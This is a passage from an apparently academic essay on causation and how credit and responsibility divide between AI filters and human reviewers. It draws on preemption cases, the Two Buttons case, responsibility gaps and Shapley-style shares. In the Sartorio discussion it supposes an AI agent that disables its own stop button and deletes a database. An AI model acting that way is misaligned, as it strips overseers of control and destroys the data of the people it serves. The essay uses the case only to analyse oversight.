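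Hitchcock's own treatment uses times instead of mechanisms. We ask whether the program has stopped by the time the AI's command arrives, and again by the time the operator's command arrives. A stopped program stays stopped unless someone restarts it. Being stopped is therefore the program's default state by the time the operator's command arrives, and the command does not cause it.

In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) test for causation without considering what would have happened if the cause had been absent. In the preliminary version of their test, they delete facts from the model until it no longer settles whether the outcome occurs. They then put the candidate cause back and check whether the outcome follows, and whether it still follows when they impose any of the other actual facts. The AI's command passes because it leads to the stop whichever facts they impose. The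 operator's command also guarantees a stop at first, by one route or the other, but it fails the test because that guarantee disappears once they impose the fact that the operator's command did not end the program.

The two commands also differ in a simpler way, because without the AI's command the program would have run for another second. Lewis reports L. A. Paul's proposal that an event depends on a cause if it would otherwise have happened later or not at all, and he extends it to cover how the event happens. If the program was deleting files, the AI's command saved any files it would have deleted in that second, and the operator's command saved nothing. When a request needs both verdicts before it can run, the order of the verdicts has no such effect.

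### Trumping

Jonathan Schaffer described a kind of preemption in which nothing cuts off the backup. In the best-known example, which Lewis credits to Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same time. The soldiers hear both orders, and they know they must obey the major if the two conflict. On Schaffer's view, they advance because of the major's order, which trumps the sergeant's.

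A warehouse robot receives "stop" from a human supervisor and an AI scheduler at the same time, and its software gives the human priority. If the scheduler had said "turn left", the robot would still have stopped, but if the supervisor had said it, the robot would have turned left. Lewis calls this dependence "influence", and on his account the supervisor's order is the cause because only that order has it.

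Collins reports an objection from Jacob Rosen that the party with priority loses its influence if it can only give one order or stay silent. It has no other order to try, and its silence would let the lower-ranking order take effect. A human who can only veto is in this position. The equation is Y = H or A whichever party has priority, so swapping the ranks would not change the outcome for any combination of choices.

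Priority starts to matter when the supervisor can also say "go". If the supervisor says "go", the robot goes even if the scheduler has signalled "stop", so the supervisor can make the system more lenient, which someone with only a veto cannot do. This gives the supervisor more control, but it changes the outcome only when the supervisor and scheduler disagree.

Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, argues that trumping is not a separate kind of preemption. Her example is a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first lock command of the day. One command arrives at 6 a.m. and another at noon. If the 6 a.m. command sets the mechanism when it arrives, the noon command is inactive from the start, and the case is early preemption. If the mechanism stores both commands and compares their times at midnight, both are complete and each is enough to lock the safe, so the case is overdetermination.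 Bernstein calls this version asymmetric and still counts the noon command as "a funny sort of cause".

An engineer could read the robot's code to find out which description fits. The software might discard the scheduler's order as soon as the supervisor's arrives, or it might store both and rank them later. But the robot would respond to every pair of orders in the same way under either program, so it would be strange if the supervisor had more control under one than the other. Priority is better understood as a power over outcomes than as a fact about which order caused this particular stop.

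### The filter example in sequence

Suppose the company in the filter example runs its two checks in sequence, so that the second sees only the requests the first has passed. If the AI filter goes first, it stops 90 of the 100 harmful requests and passes 10 to the human reviewer, who stops 8. If the reviewer goes first, the reviewer stops 80 and passes 20 to the filter, which stops 18. The system stops the same 98 requests either way, as long as the order doesn't change how either check judges a request.

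| Arrangement | Stopped by the AI alone | Stopped by the human alone | Stopped by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts at once | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| AI screens first | 90 | 8 | 0 |
| Human screens first | 18 | 80 | 0 |

Whichever check comes first stops the 72 requests that both would refuse, and this is the only difference between the two orders. The human makes 8% of the 98 blocks when the AI checks first and 82% when the human does. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code would shift in the same way if the company had combined its two checks. The human testers would have stopped 6 of the 943 dangerous commands if the classifier had come first, and 143 if the testers had.

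The order is worth recording because explaining why the system refused a particular request requires knowing which check refused it, and because a human who screens first has to read far more than one who screens second. The order may also change the outcomes, if reviewers are less careful with requests that a filter has already passed, or if a program does damage before someone stops it.

None of that happens in the filter example, however. The order of the checks doesn't change how many blocks the system would lose if either check were removed, or the reviewer's power to refuse requests. Yet the company could increase its count of human blocks tenfold by swapping the two steps, and nobody who sent a request would notice. Counting who stopped what therefore records the work done but measures control poorly. For this reason, some methods of dividing credit average over the possible orders.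 A backup that never acts may still have another kind of control.

This can happen even when a company sends every request to both checks at once. If its server closes a request on the first refusal, the filter will nearly always refuse first, and a log of first refusals would list all 72 shared blocks under the filter. Hitchcock points out that prevention differs from poisoning in this respect. When two assassins poison a cup, the victim drinks both doses and both contribute, but when two bodyguards add an antidote, only the one who acts first neutralises the poison. Vetoes work like antidotes unless the server waits for both verdicts before acting.

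### The wall and the second catcher

Preventing something that a backup would have prevented anyway is called preemptive prevention, and judgements about it are less stable than those about rocks and bottles. In an example from Michael McDermott, a fielder catches a ball heading towards a thick, high wall with a window behind it. The catch doesn't seem to have saved the window, because the ball would never have got past the wall. If the wall is replaced by a second fielder who would certainly have caught the ball, it seems much more natural to say that the first fielder saved the window, although the window would again have survived without the catch.

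John Collins suggested, as Lewis reports, that the answer depends on how far-fetched we find the ball's getting past the backup. Fielders drop balls, but a ball does not pass through a thick wall. Hitchcock turns this into advice about which variables to include. With the ball already in the air, let C be 1 if the first fielder catches it, B be 1 if the backup stops it and W be 1 if the window breaks:

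B = not C

W = not C and not B

If we set C to 0 and hold B at its actual value of 0, the window breaks, so in this model the catch saved the window. This model is right for the second fielder. For the wall, Hitchcock would leave B out of the model, because the wall's failure is too remote to take seriously. W is then 0 whatever the fielder does, so the catch did not save the window.

A second safeguard can resemble either the second fielder or the wall. Suppose a reviewer refuses an AI agent's command to delete a customer database. If the next check is a filter that misses one dangerous command in ten, it resembles the second fielder, and the reviewer saved the database. If the agent's account has no permission to delete anything, that restriction resembles the wall. The reviewer then only stopped a command that would have failed anyway, so the company should not count it as a disaster averted.

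But walls and fielders differ only in degree. If engineers improve the filter until it misses one command in a million, the reviewer's refusals will no longer seem to prevent anything, even though the reviewer works as before. Lewis leaves it to our mood whether we take the backup's failure seriously. A company can do better by using the failure rate. If the reviewer screens first and refuses 80 harmful requests, a filter that misses 10% would have let about 8 of them through, the same 8 that the but-for test credits to the reviewer.

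Approvals raise the opposite problem because they can remove a safeguard that would have stopped the action. Philosophers call it double prevention when one thing prevents another from preventing an outcome. In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) argues that double prevention counts as causation only if the safeguard was already holding the outcome back. Pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire because it releases a spring that a catch was holding. But if a fighter plane explodes before its pilot is sent to intercept a bomber, the explosion does not cause the bombing, even though the pilot would have prevented it.

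On Skow's view, a supervisor who releases a harmful request that the filter is holding causes it to go through, but one who switches the filter off in the morning does not cause a harmful request to go through in the afternoon. This distinction may fit how people talk about causes, but it would be a bad guide to control. In both cases the request would have failed if the supervisor had not acted. Switching the filter off is the greater power, because it lets through everything the filter would have caught, and an audit that counted only releases would miss that power.

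### Evidence of preemption

All these verdicts depend on knowing which check acted and which was only a backup. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) proposes a principle of presumption for cases where this is in doubt, summarized as "preemption requires proof". Under this principle, if a factor looks like a cause, we should treat it as one unless independent evidence shows that something blocked it.

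In the formal version, a factor is a putative cause if it would pass the but-for test once we changed some of the outcome's known causes, perhaps while holding other facts fixed. A theory may classify such a factor as preempted only if every change of this kind also alters some variable that is not a cause. The actual value of that variable is the evidence that something blocked the factor.

The two stop commands meet this requirement. If the AI had sent nothing, the operator's command would pass the but-for test, but R would change from 0 to 1. R is not a cause of the stop, and its actual value of 0 shows that the operator's command did not end the program. The bare model, Y = H or A, has no such variable, so both commands count as causes under the principle. The evidence has to come from something that is not a cause, because otherwise each of two simultaneous vetoes could count as proof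 that it had blocked the other.

Dyrkolbotn uses a case much like that of the two polluters to object that Halpern's modified definition breaks this rule. Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the definition, if Julie could have given him nothing instead, Jane is not part of a cause of Bob's death. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is part of one. Nothing blocked Jane's poison in either version. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's risk score should get some credit for a block even if the filter's score was enough alone. This is convincing only if any contribution, however small, makes something a cause, and Dyrkolbotn accepts that Jane would count even if she had given 1% of a dose.

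For a company with a filter and reviewers, the evidence would have to come from its logs. A log that gives only the final result, "refused", cannot show that one check preempted the other. It would need to record:

- each check's verdict, with its time on a shared clock
- whether the request was still pending when each verdict arrived
- which verdict the server acted on, and any priority rule it applied
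- any review that the server cancelled or never started because the request was already closed.

A log entry showing that the reviewer refused a request 20 seconds after the filter did, when the request was already closed, is evidence of late preemption. Early preemption is harder to document because, when the AI screens first, the log shows the 90 requests that never reached the reviewer but not which 72 of them the reviewer would have refused. The company could estimate the number by showing the reviewer a random sample of the blocked requests without acting on the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer can be expected to refuse about 16 out of 20 such requests.

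Under this principle, everyone gets credit when evidence is missing, so a company that keeps poor logs could credit its human reviewers with more blocks than one that keeps good logs. The presumption makes sense for blame, because it stops each wrongdoer from escaping blame by accusing the other. But a company that reports on its own safeguards should list blocks as undetermined when the evidence is missing.

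### When the human would have made the same mistake

Errors can be preempted too. Suppose an AI makes a wrong diagnosis alone, and the doctor would have made the same one if asked. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a rule for such cases. In the systems they consider, the AI decides when it is confident and flags the case for a human when it is not. They call an error "inevitable" if a human working without the AI would also have made it, and "avoidable" otherwise. Their rule assigns responsibility as follows:

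| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | the human who decided |
| Inevitable, not flagged | the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |
| Avoidable | the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism |

The test used a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A weak image classifier stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor, so no human took part. Letting the weak classifier decide the cases it was confident about lowered the system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.896 to 0.831. Of the 158 reported errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and not flagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The rule therefore makes the AI and the designer responsible for 156 errors and the human for 2.

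The 83 errors are the controversial ones, because flagging them would not have changed the diagnosis. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that blaming the AI for them may seem counterintuitive, but justify it with the standard that an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. Blaming the AI's own decision doesn't require this standard. The AI produced the wrong diagnosis and the doctor was only a backup, so the AI's decision caused the error in the same way that the automatic braking stopped the car. It would be odd to excuse that decision because the doctor would have made the same one.

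The designer's position is different. The flagging mechanism determined who would make the mistake, but the patient would have received the wrong diagnosis either way, so the judgment of the designer rests entirely on the standard of conduct. That standard is reasonable if the designer could not have known which cases the doctor would also get wrong, because a mechanism that fails to flag those cases will probably also miss some that the doctor would have gotten right.

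The rule could also assign an error to the AI and the designer even when the AI flagged the case and the doctor decided it. In their model, the human sees the AI's output before deciding, so a doctor who would have been right alone could follow a wrong suggestion, and their definition would count that error as avoidable. This problem could arise with real doctors, but it does not in the experiment, where they attribute all 73 avoidable errors to the AI's failure to ask.

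Applying the rule outside a simulation would also require knowing how the doctor would have judged cases they never saw, which again means sending a sample for review. The result would help identify what to fix, even where it does not change who is responsible. Better flagging could have prevented the 73 avoidable errors, but preventing the other 83 would have required a better doctor.

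## Outcomes the human and the AI control only together

When the filter and the reviewer refuse a request at the same moment, neither could have got it through alone, but they could have by both approving it. An outcome has group dependence if it would have been different had every member of some group chosen differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The outcomes of the 72 harmful requests credited to nobody under the but-for test depend on the filter and the reviewer as a group.

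The other 26 blocks do not. In 18 of them, only the filter refused. If both had chosen otherwise, the reviewer would have refused and the request would still have failed. These 18 blocks depend on the filter alone, and the 8 in which only the reviewer refused depend on the reviewer alone.

The definition also counts people whose choices have no effect. Suppose an auditor ticks a box beside each request, and the tick changes nothing. All 72 blocks then depend on the trio of filter, reviewer and auditor too, since the requests would have gone through if all three had chosen otherwise. A minimality condition, as in the Halpern–Pearl definitions, fixes this by counting a group only if no smaller group inside it passes the test. This removes the auditor. It also removes the pair of filter and reviewer for the 2 harmful requests that both approved, since a refusal by either would have stopped them.

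### Measuring how much room others leave

A veto is all or nothing, but in traffic people and machines limit one another by degrees. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one road user, i, narrows the options of another, j. They take all the accelerations that j could choose over a short period, in any direction, and keep those that would not lead to a collision. The volume of this set is V. They then compare V as it was with what it would have been if i had made the move that people normally expect, such as carrying on at the same speed:

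FeAR(i, j) = [V(i makes the expected move) − V(actual)] / [V(i makes the expected move) + ε]

FeAR stands for feasible action-space reduction. The small constant ε keeps the fraction defined when j would have had no safe options anyway, and a final step limits the score to between −1 and 1. A positive score means i took options away from j, and a negative score means i gave j more options. In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down. The robot scores 0.3 towards the pedestrian because it removed 30% of the pedestrian's safe options, and the pedestrian scores −0.1 towards the robot.

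The measure fails in the same kind of case as the but-for test. Suppose agent 2 is standing still and agents 1 and 3 accelerate towards it from opposite sides, leaving it no safe move. If agent 1 had stayed where it was, agent 3 would still have hit agent 2, and V would still be 0. Agent 1's score is therefore (0 − 0) / (0 + ε) = 0, and agent 3's is 0 for the same reason. Agent 2's score for its own movement, which reflects the options it has left, is also 0, so the measure assigns no agent any responsibility for the collision.

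George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, repair this by letting a whole group G make its expected moves at once. They work on a grid, where each agent has 17 possible moves (staying put, or going one to four steps in any of four directions), and n is the number of those moves that are safe for j:

FeAR(G, j) = [n(G makes the expected moves) − n(actual)] / [n(G makes the expected moves) + ε]

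Suppose two agents have boxed in a third, who has no safe moves but would have had ten if the other two had stayed put. The pair then scores 10 / (10 + ε), or almost 1.

Their main example is a robot that cuts through a group of seven pedestrians. The robot and one of the pedestrians block the same two moves of another pedestrian. Neither has any effect alone, because the other still blocks those moves, but the pair scores above zero. George and colleagues call this coupled influence. They call it mediated influence when an agent has no effect alone but adds to the effect of a group that already has some. The robot restricts only three of the pedestrians on the individual measure, but all seven on the group measure.

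The procedure tests single agents first, then pairs, then larger groups, to keep idle members out of the groups. After finding every agent with an effect at this level, it switches them all to their expected moves together and searches for others whose expected moves would free still more options. This produces a ranking in tiers, with mediated influence below the influence it relies on.

They also simulated three kinds of traffic, with 250 cases of each and eight agents per case, and counted the influential agents that the group measure found but the individual measure missed. The individual measure missed the most agents when they started in random places and pushed aggressively across a junction, fewer when they crossed gently in one direction, and the fewest when they moved at random. It generally missed fewer as the agents got further apart. The group measure always counts at least as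 many influential agents as the individual one, so these results show where the individual measure misses the most, but they do not show that the group measure assigns responsibility correctly. Unlike real drivers and pedestrians, the simulated agents also did not react to one another.

Both versions depend on what counts as the expected move, and anyone who makes that move scores zero by definition. In the filter example, the expected response to a harmful request is to refuse it, so a filter and reviewer who both refuse would score zero even when scored as a pair. The measure is better suited to identifying who obstructed someone than who did a job well.

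### Two buttons that nobody pressed

Joint control is hardest to judge when the outcome results from what people fail to do. *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) describes a case called Two Buttons, in which a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same time. They cannot contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a variant, worker A again fails to press, and button B, which a machine is supposed to press, jams.

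In both cases the explosion happens if A is not pressed or B is not pressed, so the equation is again Y = H or A. Sartorio uses the pair of cases to argue that people can be responsible for outcomes they did not cause. The argument has four premises:

1. Worker A is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. Worker A's failure to press does not cause the explosion when button B is jammed.
3. If it does not cause the explosion when B is jammed, it does not cause it in Two Buttons either.
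4. Nothing else that worker A did or failed to do caused the explosion.

Sartorio defends the claim that worker A is responsible by arguing that, if it were false, two wrongs would cancel out. Worker A would escape responsibility because worker B also did wrong, and worker B would escape because worker A did, although there would have been no explosion if both had done their jobs. Someone might reply that only the pair is responsible, and neither worker is. Sartorio answers that the usual examples of this involve people with an excuse, such as having grown up in a society where everyone treats some injustice as natural, and that the workers have no excuse.

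The second premise is more controversial. Sartorio argues that if failing to press a useless button causes an explosion, then someone who stays on the beach causes a child to drown even if sharks would have made rescue impossible, and a doctor who does not operate on an inoperable tumour causes the patient's death. The omission would still be a cause however many obstacles were added, so almost any omission would cause almost anything that followed. Leaving an umbrella at home in Wisconsin would cause a plant to die in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if carrying the umbrella had been someone's cue to fly there and water it.

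Defenders of the NESS test would reject this premise, because an unpressed button is enough for the explosion whatever happens to the other. They would also have to accept the result about the sharks, but not the one about the umbrella, which depends on adding a bizarre possibility to the story. Sartorio's argument therefore shows that a theory of causation must limit the possibilities it considers, but not that it must exclude a jammed button.

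Sartorio supports the third premise with a case in which two rocks hit a window together. Whether one rock broke the window cannot depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the other rock. One objection is that a person might have changed their mind, while a jammed button was certain to fail. Sartorio replies that worker A would still be responsible if worker B had been completely determined to do the wrong thing.

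If neither failure caused the explosion, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio says the cause was the workers' failure to press both buttons, which occurs if either worker fails. Similarly, a concertgoer who sits still seems rude because of a failure to clap, not because of what either hand did. Worker A is responsible for the explosion because of being responsible for this joint failure. When the button jams, the joint failure still causes the explosion, but worker A is not responsible for it. Sartorio admits to having no full explanation of why a mechanical fault makes this difference.

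In *A good cause*, Sartorio (2023) adds a case with a closer parallel in AI. A lazy swimmer ignores a drowning child while somebody else independently releases sharks that would have stopped a rescue. Similarly, an AI agent might disable its own stop button and then delete a database while the operator watches and doesn't bother to press the button. Pressing the button would have done nothing because the agent had disabled it, and disabling it made no difference because the operator didn't press it. But the database would have survived if the button had worked and the operator had pressed it.

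Sartorio holds that the cause in such cases is the fact that at least one of the two went wrong, not that both did. The outcome depends on the first fact, and a combination cannot contribute if neither of its parts does. But Sartorio would turn to a joint cause only where no process connects either person to the outcome. Each bullet from a firing squad travels to the victim, so each shot can be a cause. By that standard, two refusals that each send a stop signal could be individual causes of a block, while two approvals that never arrive would cause the block only jointly.

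### Is the AI a colleague or a jammed button?

In *Responsibility in Context*, Whittle (2017) keeps the ordinary view that responsibility for an outcome requires causing it, and rejects Sartorio's third premise instead. On this view, what causes what depends on which possibilities we take seriously. Either worker could easily have pressed a button, so both choices should be variables in a model of Two Buttons, and each worker's failure to press is then a cause. A jammed button will stay jammed, so the jam should be a fixed background condition in the model, which means Worker A's choice makes no difference.

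Two further cases show that worker A's responsibility does not depend only on whether the other party is a person or a machine. If the mechanism had a 30% chance of working right up to the explosion, Whittle thinks worker A may be responsible. If worker B was so lazy that there was no chance worker B would press, worker A is still responsible, because worker B should have pressed. The exception is if worker A knew there was no chance.

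Whittle justifies the choice of model by probabilities, duties and abilities, without assuming who is responsible. This is meant to answer the possible objection that the model is chosen to fit the verdict. It is a better explanation than Sartorio's, but duties are hard to apply to machines, because a safety mechanism is also supposed to press its button. Whittle concedes that the difference between the two cases may disappear on a rival approach, which starts from how a system should normally work.

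Suppose a plant shuts down in an emergency only if both an operator and an AI monitor confirm a leak. There is a leak, but the operator ignores it and the monitor wrongly judges it harmless, so the plant explodes. If the monitor is like a colleague, the operator is responsible for the explosion, but if it is like a jammed button, the operator is responsible only for not trying to shut the plant down.

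On Sartorio's account, whether the human is responsible for the explosion depends on whether the other failure was a moral agent's. If an AI is not a moral agent, replacing a colleague with software would relieve the remaining human of responsibility, even if they acted the same way. We could avoid that result by tracing the monitor's failure to careless developers, since the explosion would again result from people behaving badly, but this works only if somebody was careless.

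On Whittle's account, whether the monitor is more like a colleague or a jammed button depends on whether it might have confirmed the leak. A monitor that misses one leak in ten at random might have, so it seems more like a colleague. One that always makes the same mistake on the same sensor readings could not have, so it seems more like a jammed button, at least on this occasion. The operator usually wouldn't know which kind the monitor was.

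So the verdict on the operator depends on facts about the AI that don't change what the operator did or could have achieved. In every version, confirming the leak would not have prevented the explosion. Judging the operator for ignoring the leak, and for the risk this created, is therefore safer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) treats raising the probability of a bad outcome as a ground for responsibility separate from causing it. If the monitor had a 30% chance of confirming the leak, the operator's inaction raised the probability of an explosion from 70% to 100%.

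### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap, or void, occurs when something goes wrong and no individual is responsible for it, even if a group is. *Higher-Order Responsibility*, by Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov, defines the gap as the set of all combinations of choices that break a rule and leave nobody responsible in the strict sense, which requires having a strategy that works whatever the others do.

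In Jiang and Naumov's example, two factories each have enough pollutant to kill the fish. If they decide at the same time whether to dump it, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Suppose instead that factory A decides first and factory B sees what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, nobody is responsible for the deaths, but A could have avoided this gap by holding back, since B would then have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility for the gap second-order responsibility.

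| Who dumps | Responsible if they decide at once | Responsible if A decides first | Second-order responsible if A decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | nobody | nobody | A |
| Only B | nobody | B | not needed |
| Both | nobody | nobody | A |

With more parties, there can also be a gap at the second order, then at the third, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once in a fixed order, and some combination of choices would have respected the rule, at least one of them is responsible at order n or below. They prefer this to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome, because members of a group can blame one another in a circle.

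Suppose the filter and then the reviewer wrongly refuse a harmless request. The filter is second-order responsible and the reviewer is not responsible at all, though both made the same mistake. If the reviewer goes first, the responsibility falls on the reviewer instead. This is half of the cancelling that Sartorio objected to, since one wrong still excuses the other. The method assigns responsibility for every bad outcome, but a company could shift it by changing the order of its checks. Responsibility that falls on the filter would have to pass to the people who own or built it.

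Making decisions in sequence closes the responsibility gap only if it gives somebody the power to prevent the bad outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* illustrates this with a dance team that must send a woman and a man in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles each have red, white and blue costumes, and the judges disqualify them because all three choose different colours. If they choose at the same time, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible.

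When either party's refusal is final, changing who decides first does not prevent a responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. Nobody is therefore responsible for the execution in the strict sense, and letting the governor decide first only reverses the roles. The same gap arises when an AI and a human must both approve an action and the AI refuses.

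Naumov and Jia Tao proved that, when everyone can see the earlier steps of a decision, there is no gap for any outcome if and only if every possible course of the decision reaches a point where one party can guarantee either result. They call this an "elected dictatorship". A company could create one by letting its reviewer go last and either block what the filter passed or release what the filter blocked. The gap would close only because the reviewer would then control the outcome alone.

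### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

The strict test asks a lot, and a weaker one leaves fewer gaps. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, distinguish three ways of being causally responsible for an outcome:

- Active responsibility means that the agent's own actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
- Passive responsibility means that the agent could have prevented the outcome, given what the others actually did.
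- Contributive responsibility means that the agent belonged to some group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and that the group's actions would not have guaranteed it without the agent's.

None of the three applies to an outcome that was inevitable from the start.

Parker and colleagues show why they need the third kind with an example in which three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man's push guaranteed the fall by itself, and no man could have prevented it by stopping alone. But any two of them guaranteed it, so all three are contributively responsible. The definitions give these results for the reviewer in the filter example.

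| What happened | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refused, so the request failed | yes | no | yes |
| Only the reviewer refused, so it failed | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the filter refused, so it failed | no | no | no |
| Both approved, so it went through | no | yes | yes |

Unless an outcome was inevitable, someone is contributively responsible for it. Together, the choices of everyone who acted guaranteed the outcome. If we remove people from this group one at a time, either the remaining choices stop guaranteeing the outcome at some point, and the person just removed is contributively responsible, or the outcome is still guaranteed when nobody is left, which means it was inevitable.

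Under these definitions, worker A's responsibility also depends on whether the machine is classified as an agent. If an engineer includes the jammed button in the starting conditions, the explosion is inevitable and worker A is not responsible in any of the three senses. If the engineer instead lists the mechanism as an agent that might have pressed the button, worker A is actively and contributively responsible for the same failure. Whether the human is found responsible for an accident with an AI system could therefore depend on how the report classifies the AI.

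Passive responsibility is more useful before anything has happened. Parker and colleagues prove that agents with a shared, achievable goal will achieve it, even if they cannot communicate, as long as each chooses a plan that could never leave it passively responsible for missing the goal. In Two Buttons, a worker who doesn't press might have been able to prevent the explosion, because the other might press. A worker who presses runs no such risk, so if both follow the rule, both press. But such a plan does not always exist. When all three dancers choose at once, Ann may find that a different colour from the one she picked would have saved the team, whichever she picks.

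### Who holds the pair's control?

Group dependence addresses the worry that nobody controlled the 72 shared blocks, but we can learn little about the reviewer from it. If the company hired a reviewer who refused every request without reading it, the number of harmful requests whose outcome depended on the reviewer and the AI together would rise from 72 to 90.

The pair's control also doesn't give the reviewer any extra power. "They could have let the request through" describes a combination of two choices, and the reviewer could make only one of them. Two factories might have agreed not to pollute, but a reviewer cannot make an agreement with a filter. Whoever sets the filter's rules and writes the reviewer's instructions could have changed both verdicts. If one manager does both, that manager has the control over those 72 requests that neither check has, but may never have seen any of them.

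## Dividing the credit into shares

The filter and the reviewer both refuse 72 of the 100 harmful requests, so a company that wants to measure its reviewers' contribution has to decide whether to credit the reviewer with all 72, none, or some fraction. A share of control is a number that represents how much of the credit for an outcome goes to one contributor. Several ways of calculating it give the same answer for two simultaneous vetoes but different answers once a system has more parts.

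### How far a choice was from mattering

A choice is pivotal if it settles the outcome, given what everyone else actually chose. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far a choice was from being pivotal. If the choice was a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the choice became pivotal. If the choice was not a cause, its degree is 0.

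The main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is pivotal, so k is 0 and each vote has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each vote would have a degree of 1/501.

When the filter and the reviewer both refuse a request, taking away either refusal would make the other pivotal, so each has a degree of 1/2. When only one of them refuses, that refusal has a degree of 1. Over the 100 harmful requests, the reviewer's degrees add up to 8 + 36 = 44 and the filter's to 18 + 36 = 54. The two totals sum to 98, the number of requests blocked.

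This looks like a division of credit only because of how vetoes work. If both parties wrongly approve a request, a refusal from either would have stopped it, so each approval has a degree of 1 and the total for that one outcome is 2. In the 6–5 election, the total is 6. Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

They also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person can expect to have for an outcome, given what they know before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same calculation works for credit. Suppose a reviewer refuses a harmful request without seeing the filter's decision, but knows that the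 filter refuses nine out of ten such requests. The reviewer's expected degree of responsibility is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Over the reviewer's 80 refusals, the total is again 44.

The formula counts changes and ignores their size. Halpern imagines one voter with 8 votes and another with 3, both supporting the winner. If each has to cast all their votes the same way, the larger voter has a degree of 1 and the smaller has 0. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, because those 3 votes would decide the election if the larger voter split 4–4. The smaller voter would still have 1/2 if they had only one vote and the larger voter had 1,000. If an opponent also cast 1,000 votes the other way, the single vote would break the tie, and both the smaller and larger voter would have a degree of 1.

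Likewise, when a system blocks a request because its risk scores add up to at least 80, a filter that gives 100 has a degree of 1. A reviewer who gives 60 has a degree of 1/2 if the filter could have given a middling score, but 0 if the filter could only give 0 or 100.

One remedy Halpern considers is to count how many of the possible changes would make a choice pivotal. Three of the eight other ways to divide the larger voter's 8 votes make the smaller voter pivotal, so the smaller voter would get 3/8. Another remedy is to give heavier contributions more weight, but this does not always help. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person 1/2 and propose weights so that the first gets more. But removing either load would have saved the porch,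 so Chockler and Halpern's own definition gives each person 1. The weighted version also gives each person 1, because it weighs only the other changes needed to make a person's contribution pivotal, and here none are needed.

### Measures that add up to one

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, require the shares for each outcome to add up to 1. Building on the NESS test, they list every set of actual choices that would have been sufficient for the outcome and count the sets in which a given choice is necessary. That choice's share is its count divided by the total of everyone's counts.

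Two vetoes give three sufficient sets: the reviewer's veto alone, the filter's veto alone, and both together. Each veto is necessary only in the set that contains it alone, so each has a count of 1 and a share of 1/2.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953, takes a different route. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records what each adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders. With two parties there are only two orders, so

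human's share = ½ × (what the human achieves alone) + ½ × (what the human adds to the AI).

In the filter example, the reviewer blocks 80 requests when screening first and 8 when screening after the filter, which blocks 90 on its own. The reviewer's share is the average of its two counts, ½ × 80 + ½ × 8 = 44, and the filter's share is ½ × 90 + ½ × 18 = 54. The company can no longer change these shares by swapping the two steps. Splitting the 72 shared blocks equally gives the same result. If Anthropic had combined its two checks for Claude Code, the human testers' share would have been 6 + 68.5 = 74.5 of the 943 dangerous commands.

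A weakness of equal splitting is that the reviewer's percentage share hardly changes with overlap. If the reviewer catches only requests that the filter also catches, the system stops 90 requests, and the reviewer's share is 40 of them, or 44%. If the two judge independently, the reviewer's share is 44 of 98, or 45%. Yet removing the reviewer lets no more harmful requests through in the first case and 8 more in the second.

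Braham and van Hees reject the Shapley value because one of its axioms requires the values from two situations to add up when the situations are combined. They argue that combining situations creates new causal relations, so there is no reason to expect the values to add up. This objection is weak for a tally of separate requests, where the verdict on one request doesn't affect the next. But the choice of measure matters a great deal for a single outcome with more than two contributors.

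In one of their own examples, a committee passes a proposal if its first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. A review system could likewise block a request if a human reviewer refuses it or if at least three of four AI models do. Suppose all five refuse.

| Measure | Reviewer | Each AI model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
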